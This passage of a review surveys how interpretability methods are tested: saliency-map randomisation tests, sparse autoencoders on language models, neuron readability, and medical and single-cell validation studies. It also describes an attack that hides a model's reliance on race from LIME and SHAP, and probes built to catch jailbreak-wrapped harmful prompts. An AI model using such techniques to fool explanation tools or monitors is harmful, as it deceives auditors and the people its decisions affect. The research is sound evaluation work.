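The attack still works. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the COMPAS result almost exactly and found that the attack's success depends on how good the detector is. The attack had little effect on LIME until the detector was fairly good (an F1 score of about 0.75), when its effect rose sharply. Its effect on SHAP grew gradually from a score of about 0.5. Multiplying the two methods' scores together gave better resistance to existing attacks, but the team had not built an attack aimed at the combination, so its real strength is unknown. A SHAP chart that shows no reliance on race is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores race if the chart comes from an interested party, a problem that matters more in court than in a laboratory. These results do not show that SHAP is wrong about an honestly built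 model.

### Caveats in print by the end of 2020

An applied researcher writing in 2020 could not have known about the criticisms by Yona and Greenfeld or Binder and colleagues, and might reasonably have thought the randomisation test was more decisive than it is. But the following caveats were already public, mostly as free preprints, in places where doctors and lawyers seldom look.

- 2016: Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible and misleading.
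- October 2017: Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that nearly invisible changes to an image can alter its explanation while the prediction stays the same.
- November 2017: Kindermans and colleagues published further ways to manipulate saliency maps.
- 2018: Nie, Zhang and Patel gave a theoretical argument that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image.
- June 2018: Sundararajan and Taly showed that dropping the signs from a heatmap can hide the difference between a trained network and a random one.
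- October 2018: Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are random, and that people can't detect this by eye.
- February 2019: Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can give the same prediction.
- June 2019: Dombrowski and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image can greatly change its explanation, and proposed defences.
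- August 2019: Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the verdict on attention depends on the task and on whether the user needs a plausible or a faithful explanation.
- November 2019: Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can hide a model's reliance on race from LIME and SHAP.
- By October 2020: Hooker and colleagues had proposed deleting the pixels a heatmap ranks highest and retraining the classifier, a test that *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies alongside the randomisation tests. If accuracy barely falls, the heatmap missed the pixels that matter.

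## Laboratory tests of sparse autoencoders

The first gradient heatmaps appeared in 2013, and five years later some of their successors failed a randomisation test. Sparse autoencoders went through the same cycle in about eighteen months. The founding papers appeared in the autumn of 2023, and by March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had cut back its work on the method.

The method's developers knew from the start that they had no reliable way to tell whether an SAE was working. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number to guide them but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They relied instead on whether the features made sense to a person, how often each one was active, how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, and how it did on toy data where they knew the right answer.

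### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

The first papers used small models, which left open whether the method would work on a model that people use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size commercial model from Anthropic. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the SAEs had trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery or errors in code, and changing their strength changed the model's output to match. Anthropic also strengthened the most famous feature, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, to produce a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in its answers.

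Templeton and colleagues also wrote that their set of features was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, for example, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. They added that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features captured what the model computes.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, welcomes the work but raises the concern that naming a feature after its strongest examples, as in "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time the feature is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Figures from Bricken's group are consistent with this. Where their Arabic feature was strongly active, 98% of the text was in Arabic script, compared with 25% where it was barely active.

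### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The DeepMind team had published Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs, and wanted to know whether the method justified the effort. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems, such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025 in a collection of research notes, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*.

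The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The competitor was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The SAE version does the same with a small set $K$ of SAE features:

$$s_{\text{linear}}=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}+b,\qquad s_{\text{SAE}}=\sum_{i\in K}w_i c_i+b$$

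A high score $s$ means "harmful". The linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less prone to this, so the team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts. To test this, they took 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts from different datasets. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to trick a model into complying, and used two of the jailbreaks only in the test. They also made harmless prompts that look dangerous, for instance by asking only how many words an alarming text contains.

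The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

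In a follow-up experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones with the original SAEs. The SAE had discarded information useful for recognising harmful intent in a new setting.

The SAEs did help the team inspect the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, and the fixes also helped the linear probe.

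Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority "for the moment". They called the probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction, and also cited failures that other groups had reported on related tasks. They said the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, but they did not consider the method useless and kept it in their toolkit.

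Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test the main claims about SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield better detectors, because a detector that uses few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. The DeepMind team had also written in their own notes that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should do better. Their result is therefore good evidence about which tool to use for catching harmful prompts, but much weaker evidence about whether SAE features correspond to anything in the model, since "harmful intent" may not be a single concept there.

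### Other comparisons with simple methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs, using few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. SAE probes still did not consistently beat ordinary ones. SAEs also looked promising for finding flaws in datasets, but simple methods gave similar results. The researchers wrote that they could not rule out uses on other tasks.

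In a blog post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results". Each time, the SAEs' advantage disappeared once they had worked hard on the competing method. They had wanted SAEs to win, and they called the new results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. An early positive result for an SAE may therefore reflect the effort put into the comparison more than the merits of the SAE.

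Wu and colleagues (2025) tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a chosen concept. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, the team took 500 concepts and found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that best predicted each concept's presence in a text. They then amplified that feature and had a language model judge whether the reply was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than SAE steering, and so did retraining the model on examples. Four simpler methods also beat the SAE at detecting the concepts.

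Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same SAE several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that only about 30% of the features recurred from run to run. Bricken's group did find similar features in a second model, but the Arabic feature and others like it may belong to the stable 30%. A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, because if a model contains more concepts than the SAE has room for, each run may pick up a different selection. Since the features vary between runs, the output of a single run can't be treated as a definitive list of the model's concepts.

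### Leaving parts of the autoencoder random

Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the randomisation tests for heatmaps to SAEs and still found features in language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues, who list that result among the method's known problems, ran two tests in February 2026. They built artificial data with known features for one, and for the other they kept the real language model but randomised parts of the SAE.

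For the first test they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and called these the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of SAE, giving each exactly 3,200 features to fill and the correct average number of active ones. To measure reconstruction they used explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

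which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. To measure recovery, they matched each true feature with the SAE feature pointing most nearly the same way.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. One of the three, BatchTopK, closely matched 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9%. The team then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

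How can an SAE rebuild the data so well from the wrong parts? A case with two features gives the idea. Suppose a network represents "red" as the direction $(1,0)$ and "triangle" as $(0,1)$, so that a red triangle produces the activation $(1,1)$. An SAE with the two true features needs both:

$$(1,1)=1\cdot(1,0)+1\cdot(0,1),\qquad \text{sparsity penalty}=2$$

An SAE with a single "red triangle" feature rebuilds the same activation exactly:

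$$(1,1)=1.41\cdot(0.71,\,0.71),\qquad \text{sparsity penalty}=1.41$$

Training favours the second option because it gives a lower loss, although the network itself has no such unit. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, credit the general argument to Till (2024). Korznikov's artificial features occurred independently, so common combinations can't explain the failure in that test. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, though, many sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well, so a good reconstruction does not identify the true set.

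The second test used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. The team built three random baselines. In the first, the decoder's feature directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder was trained. In the second, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the third, the encoder's directions, which determine when each feature is active, were random and fixed, and training changed only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

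The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on all three tests. On interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the SAEs 0.90. This score measures how often a language model, given only a feature's description, correctly predicts whether a passage activates the feature. On probing, which here means detecting a concept from one feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, the baselines scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. That test swaps feature values to make a model answer, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other answers about Paris.

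Each headline number for the baselines is the best of the three, however, and no single baseline did that well throughout. These are the scores for the BatchTopK design:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
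| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines were just as uneven in interpretability. The version with restricted decoder directions came close to the trained SAE, but with a random encoder only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with individual baselines 30 times, across two models, three layers and two designs. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong a summary of those tests.

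"Random" needs care too, because something is learning in every baseline. The restricted decoder, the most successful of the three, has more freedom than its description suggests. Any unit vector $\mathbf{d}$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $\mathbf{r}$ has the form

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$. If it picks a direction that the model really uses, the feature will have a similarity of 0.6 to that direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that such a feature has essentially no chance of pointing exactly at any given true direction. That is correct, but a partial match may be enough to score well. They did tighten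 the limit to 0.95, which cuts the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31, and the probing and editing scores fell only slightly.

Even with these reservations, the main conclusion holds. If an SAE whose directions are mostly random scores 0.87 for interpretability, a score of 0.90 can't show that another SAE has found the model's concepts. Probing and editing scores can't show this either. As Korznikov and colleagues point out for probing, some of an SAE's tens of thousands of features will line up with almost any concept by chance.

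The new results don't show that trained features are meaningless. A test that a poor SAE can pass is weak, but a good SAE will pass it too. Evidence about a particular feature can also hold when the average result is bad. The new results don't contradict what Bricken's group found by switching off their Arabic feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". People who turn it into "SAEs are no better than random" read too much into the scores, as did those who took high scores for proof.

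### An audit of the benchmarks

In a May 2026 study, Chanin tested six measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of benchmarks for SAEs. Chanin ran each measure repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and compared the scores with the ground truth on artificial data containing 16,384 known features.

Two of the six measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as treating all doctors as men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features linked to gender are switched off. Chanin built a perfect SAE by copying the true features into it, but at the measure's standard setting it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one category damages only the classifier for that category. Its scores fell as the SAEs trained, which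 would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The most reliable measure for improving SAEs was a probing test based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni's group, whose work had exposed weaknesses in SAEs. Even this test did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing against the ground truth, because both require real language and the artificial data contains none.

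Chanin's repeated runs used the same layer of the same model as Korznikov's tests, so they give a rough standard for judging Korznikov's results. Interpretability scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable, and one-feature probing scores by about 0.035. By that standard, training gives a small but real advantage on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87), while the difference on probing (0.72 against 0.69) could be noise.

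Smith and colleagues had noticed another weakness in the interpretability score, which is usually an unweighted average over all features. An SAE could get an excellent average if most of its features represented particular pairs of words, which are easy to describe, even if a few features that nobody can interpret did most of the reconstruction. They recommended weighting each feature by how often it is active.

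O'Neill and colleagues argued that an SAE for general text uses most of its limited features on common patterns, so they trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the researchers used automated and human checks to identify features for clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Narrowing the subject may well fix gaps like the missing London boroughs. But in Korznikov's artificial data, explained variance was not a reliable measure of whether an SAE had found the true features, so the improvement doesn't establish that the medical features are the model's own.

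### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues think the enthusiasts and the sceptics are both partly right. In the experiments that went badly for SAEs, the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect, amplify or remove it. Plenty of other methods can do that. A linear probe even has an advantage at detection, because the SAE's features contain no information beyond what is in the original activations, and usually less. The successes they cite are searches for concepts that the researcher has not named in advance. Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers, and Lindsey and colleagues looked for the concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A linear probe can't be used to start either search, because training one requires labelled examples of a concept the researcher has already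 chosen.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer. Such a concept can be a familiar one, like surprise, and need not be new to science. This distinction matters once biologists take up the method.

Their distinction explains most of the pattern. Discovery also has the advantage that other people can check the result without trusting the SAE. If a feature suggests that surprise attracts readers, an experimenter can write surprising headlines and count the clicks. However, comparisons with other methods are lacking. Kantamneni's group matched the SAE's performance with simpler methods when looking for unexpected flaws in a dataset, which is also a search for unknowns. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that aren't necessarily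 the true ones. The researcher thought SAEs potentially useful for generating hypotheses, but said it was unclear whether they beat techniques that need fewer resources.

The negative result on steering now also looks weaker. Wu and colleagues chose each feature by how well it detected a concept in text, but a feature that is active when a model reads about bridges does not necessarily make the model write about bridges. Arad and colleagues (2025), whom Peng and colleagues cite among the more positive results, found that SAEs steer much better when researchers choose features by their effect on the output. Wu's comparison is therefore evidence against choosing features by how well they detect a concept, but weaker evidence against SAE steering in general.

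### Whether single neurons were readable all along

The objections so far concern how well SAEs work, but in October and November 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, questioned whether they are needed. The usual argument for SAEs starts from superposition, the idea that networks pack many concepts into few neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition.

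Some of that evidence came from Cammarata. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of neurons for dogs. It became the standard illustration of superposition. According to Cammarata, they never saw another such circuit, and later layers of the network do not recover the car feature from those neurons, although the theory requires them to. The hypothesis shaped years of work on real networks and relied heavily on this one example, though researchers had other grounds for believing it, including small artificial networks in which Bricken's colleagues had watched superposition arise.

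Cammarata instead attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's later layers to faults in its architecture. After standard improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The essay also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model. About 90% of its neuron "poles" (the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's range) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Bricken's group had scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

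Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees a single concept growing branches, but a stricter judge might count two or three. Cammarata labels the essay a working hypothesis.

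Bricken's group had also shown that neurons can mix meanings without any superposition. Take four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by its own word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If it is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two. The average losses are

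$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2\approx 0.69$$

The neuron that mixes A and B gives the better model. So even if Cammarata is right that superposition was the wrong explanation, some neurons may still have unrelated functions, and the only way to find out how many is to inspect them.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more systematic measurements on a larger Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in one type of layer, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on a small share of strong activations. They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description,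 a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The 95% figure deserves the same caution as the scores for SAEs, since telling activating passages from random ones is the kind of test on which Korznikov's half-random features did well. The experiments on the network are better evidence. When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Neurons are also parts of the model itself, so researchers need to check only whether the description fits, and not whether a second network produced the feature being described. If the findings hold up, SAEs solve a smaller problem than their developers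 supposed, though the features they find could still be useful.

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) replied within days in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praising the work and asking which texts Goodfire had used. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so testingthewaters wanted to see the same experiments on nonsense, jailbreaks, and patterns introduced for the first time in the prompt. The 2.9% figure is an average, so switching off the weak activations would barely change it if they matter mainly for rare and strange inputs.

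## The tests repeated on medical and biological data

Results about an interpretability method depend on the data used to test it, and most of the laboratory tests used photographs, film reviews or general text. A radiologist could reasonably doubt that the same failures would occur with X-rays, and a biologist could doubt it for gene measurements. Adebayo's group had tried one set of X-rays, and Jain and Wallace had tried two sets of hospital notes, but these were small parts of papers written for computer scientists. Several applied researchers have since run similar tests on their own data and found many of the same failures, though not always in the same methods.

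### Heatmaps of moles and chest X-rays

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), Young, Booth and colleagues tried a version of the randomisation test on skin images, ten months after the full paper on the test. They trained 30 networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles, using 6,017 magnified photographs. Doctors look for signs of melanoma at the border of a mole, so a heatmap that only traced edges would look medically sensible. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, an approximate form of SHAP, both passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers randomised layers of a network.

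More worryingly, three networks with the same accuracy (an AUROC of 0.85) produced noticeably different heatmaps for the same pictures. In one case, a network identified a melanoma with 99.9% confidence while another classified it as harmless with 99.6% confidence, and the second network's heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues thought heatmaps could help expose shortcuts like this one but needed more work before they could give doctors clinically meaningful information.

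A radiology group in Boston then ran the tests on chest X-rays, using code from Adebayo. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) found that Grad-CAM was more sensitive than the other methods to random weights and labels. Adebayo joined them for a longer study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which required each of eight methods to meet four criteria. The study covered two tasks, detecting pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in 10,675 X-rays and detecting pneumonia in 14,863.

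- *Localisation.* The heatmap should match the region that experts marked better than a fixed picture does. The fixed picture is the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation data, and it is the same for every patient.
- *Randomisation.* Randomising the weights should change the heatmap at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would.
- *Repeatability.* Two networks of the same design, trained separately, should give similar heatmaps, with a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.5.
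- *Reproducibility.* Two networks of different designs should also give similar heatmaps, by the same standard.

In the table, the first answer is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image, and XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

| Method | Localisation | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
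| Plain gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Integrated Gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Backprop | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
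| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

No method met all four criteria on either task. In the localisation test, only XRAI beat the fixed picture, which contains no information about the patient. Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pixel inside the marked region has a higher heatmap value than every pixel outside it. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224 and the fixed picture 0.142, while a network trained to draw the outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients variant located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

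Guided Backprop, the best-known failure on photographs, passed the randomisation test here. But the pass mark was different, because it was based on a comparison with other patients' maps. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that traces edges probably gives fairly similar maps for any two patients, which would make the test easier to pass. Comparing patients' maps is also fairer to the less noisy methods than using a raw similarity score, which Binder and colleagues had criticised for rewarding noise.

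The two similarity criteria are harder to justify as tests of an explanation. Arun and colleagues acknowledged that nothing requires two networks to rely on the same evidence, but described some agreement as desirable. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues trained one network five times to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The heatmaps again differed between runs, although the accuracy did not. Repeatability also depends on the method. In an earlier comparison on brain scans, described in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the most repeatable maps of four methods. LRP passes the output score backwards through a network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs.

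### What a radiologist's outline can measure

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, set a more demanding standard for localisation, the performance of other radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 chest X-rays, and these outlines served as the truth. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which gave a human score to compare with the heatmaps of seven saliency methods. The main measure was intersection over union:

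$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}$$

A patch that covers a lesion completely but is four times its size scores 0.25. Because radiologists disagree about exact borders, the researchers also used a more lenient measure, the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the true outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods but was still 24% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on hits, averaged over the ten findings. It did worst on lung lesions, where the gaps were 76% and 66%. It had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces). Grad-CAM had most trouble with small, long or irregular shapes, and Saporta and colleagues suspected that its coarse grid was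 the cause. When software stretches 14 cells across an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, which is wider than a small nodule.

The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap landed on the device only 36% of the time. The heatmap may have misrepresented what the network used, the network may have inferred the device from something else in the picture, or both. Saporta and colleagues explain that comparing a heatmap with an outline of the device can't settle which.

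Agreement with a radiologist therefore measures plausibility, or success at finding the disease, and does not by itself measure faithfulness. Arun and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. A faithful heatmap of that network would highlight the tube and score badly, because much of the tube lies outside the outline of the collapsed lung. An unfaithful heatmap could score well, and XRAI is close to a real case of this. It was the best of the eight methods at finding both diseases but failed the randomisation test on both.

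Localisation scores still matter when a hospital wants to know where the disease is. For that purpose, Arun and colleagues recommended networks trained to find or outline the disease, which scored higher than every saliency method on their data.

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and gradually enlarges the cup, a hollow in the disc where the nerve leaves the eye. For *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained 20 networks of four designs on 739 photographs of this disc and applied nine saliency methods. They counted how often each sector was the most important one across the images. The heatmaps generally disagreed with the medical criteria, and the background was among the three most influential areas. The methods also disagreed with each other, though networks of the same design gave somewhat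 similar results. Sigut and colleagues concluded that heatmaps may be of limited use as explanations for this disease. Their results also leave open whether the networks really used the background or the heatmaps were misleading.

In another eye study, by Singh and colleagues, ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backprop highly as an explanation. Arun and colleagues mention this with some concern, given their own results for the method. The rating shows that the maps look right to specialists, who had no way to see whether the maps reflected how the network worked.

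One way around the problem is to score heatmaps without using the outlines. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* scores heatmaps on brain scans and COVID-19 X-rays by how closely their brightness corresponds to the network's predictions. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it has some of the same difficulties as covering up parts of an image.

### Attention in patient records

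Jain and Wallace brought the attention debate to medicine in April 2019, two months after their paper "Attention is not Explanation". *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) tested attention on two collections of patient records and four prediction tasks. Attention improved the predictions by about 10 points of AUROC, but the researchers found it "decidedly less clear" that the weights gave meaningful support for those predictions.

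That same month, *ClinicalBERT* (2019) introduced a Transformer that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, and stated that it "provides interpretable predictions". The evidence was a picture of one of the model's 144 attention heads for a single sentence about heart failure.

Many clinical models instead read a series of measurements over time, such as blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. *DeepSOFA*, an intensive-care model from 2019, uses attention to highlight the hours that mattered most for its estimate of a patient's risk of death. *When Attention Fails* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) tested whether such attention is stable by training 1,000 variants of one recurrent network with an attention layer, changing only the random starting weights. The tasks were to predict death and to sort patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention scores varied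 significantly across the variants, which did not consistently pick out the same measurements at the same times.

Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an interpretability tool for clinical decisions. They also take the inconsistency as a challenge to faithfulness, which is a weaker inference. Creatinine and urine output both carry information about the kidneys. If one network relied mainly on creatinine and another on urine output, they could predict equally well, but accurate explanations of them would have to differ.

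The experiment is better evidence against reading attention as information about the patient. A hospital installs one network, but a different random starting point could easily have given its developers any of the other 999. If the hours that attention highlights change with the starting point, they can't show which hours were medically decisive.

Attention did better in a test of faithfulness itself. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares clinical models with and without attention, and finds attention effective for interpretability on all the tasks "when leveraged properly". It also finds that several other methods are too unreliable to trust, and that LIME and Kernel SHAP need too much computation for clinical time series. Attention could be faithful to each network and still vary between networks, so the finding about attention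 is compatible with Yadav and Subbian's data, though not with their broadest conclusion.

### Attention in models of single cells

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models of the cell. Both are Transformers that take genes in place of words, and both were trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million single cells. The activity of two genes can rise and fall together, a pattern called co-expression, without either controlling the other, for instance because a third gene controls both. The attention weight between two genes is therefore not enough to show that one controls the other, since it may reflect only co-expression.

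*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this against an experiment that had turned down thousands of genes, one at a time, in a leukaemia cell line. The task was to predict which other genes would change each time. Attention weights from Geneformer scored an AUROC of 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 for the plain correlation between two genes' activity, which needs no model. A gene's variability from cell to cell predicted the changes better than either, scoring 0.881.

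A ranking by variability is the same whichever gene the experimenters turn down, so it can't contain any information about which gene controls which. It still scores well on the benchmark, probably because some genes change after almost any disturbance. To allow for this, Kendiukhov combined variability with two other single-gene statistics, and the combination scored 0.895. Adding the attention weights changed the score by −0.0004, across 559,720 pairs of genes.

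Kendiukhov then switched off the 50 attention heads, out of 324, that best matched a database of known regulatory links. The score fell from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant change. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it more, to 0.697.

Retina cells were an exception. There, attention clearly beat correlation, scoring about 0.75 to correlation's 0.66, but variability alone scored 0.87. In an experiment that turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation. "Attention captures co-expression" is therefore a rather loose summary. The better-supported result is that attention added nothing useful to simple facts about single genes. Kendiukhov also notes that predicting what changes after an intervention differs from finding direct regulatory links, because a change can pass from gene to gene.

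### Sparse autoencoders on cell and DNA models

Attention weights are only one part of a Transformer, so the missing regulatory information might be elsewhere in the network. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search the activations of every layer of both models. The SAEs found 82,525 active features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they shared an entry in five biological databases more often than chance would predict. About 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features passed. Many corresponded to well-known processes, such as cell division or DNA repair.

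Switching features off gave some evidence that Geneformer uses them. For 50 well-labelled features, the typical effect on the output was 2.36 times as large for genes that matched the label as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so the effect was about the same for both groups, but that test used a dummy value for every gene's activity because the original values were no longer available.

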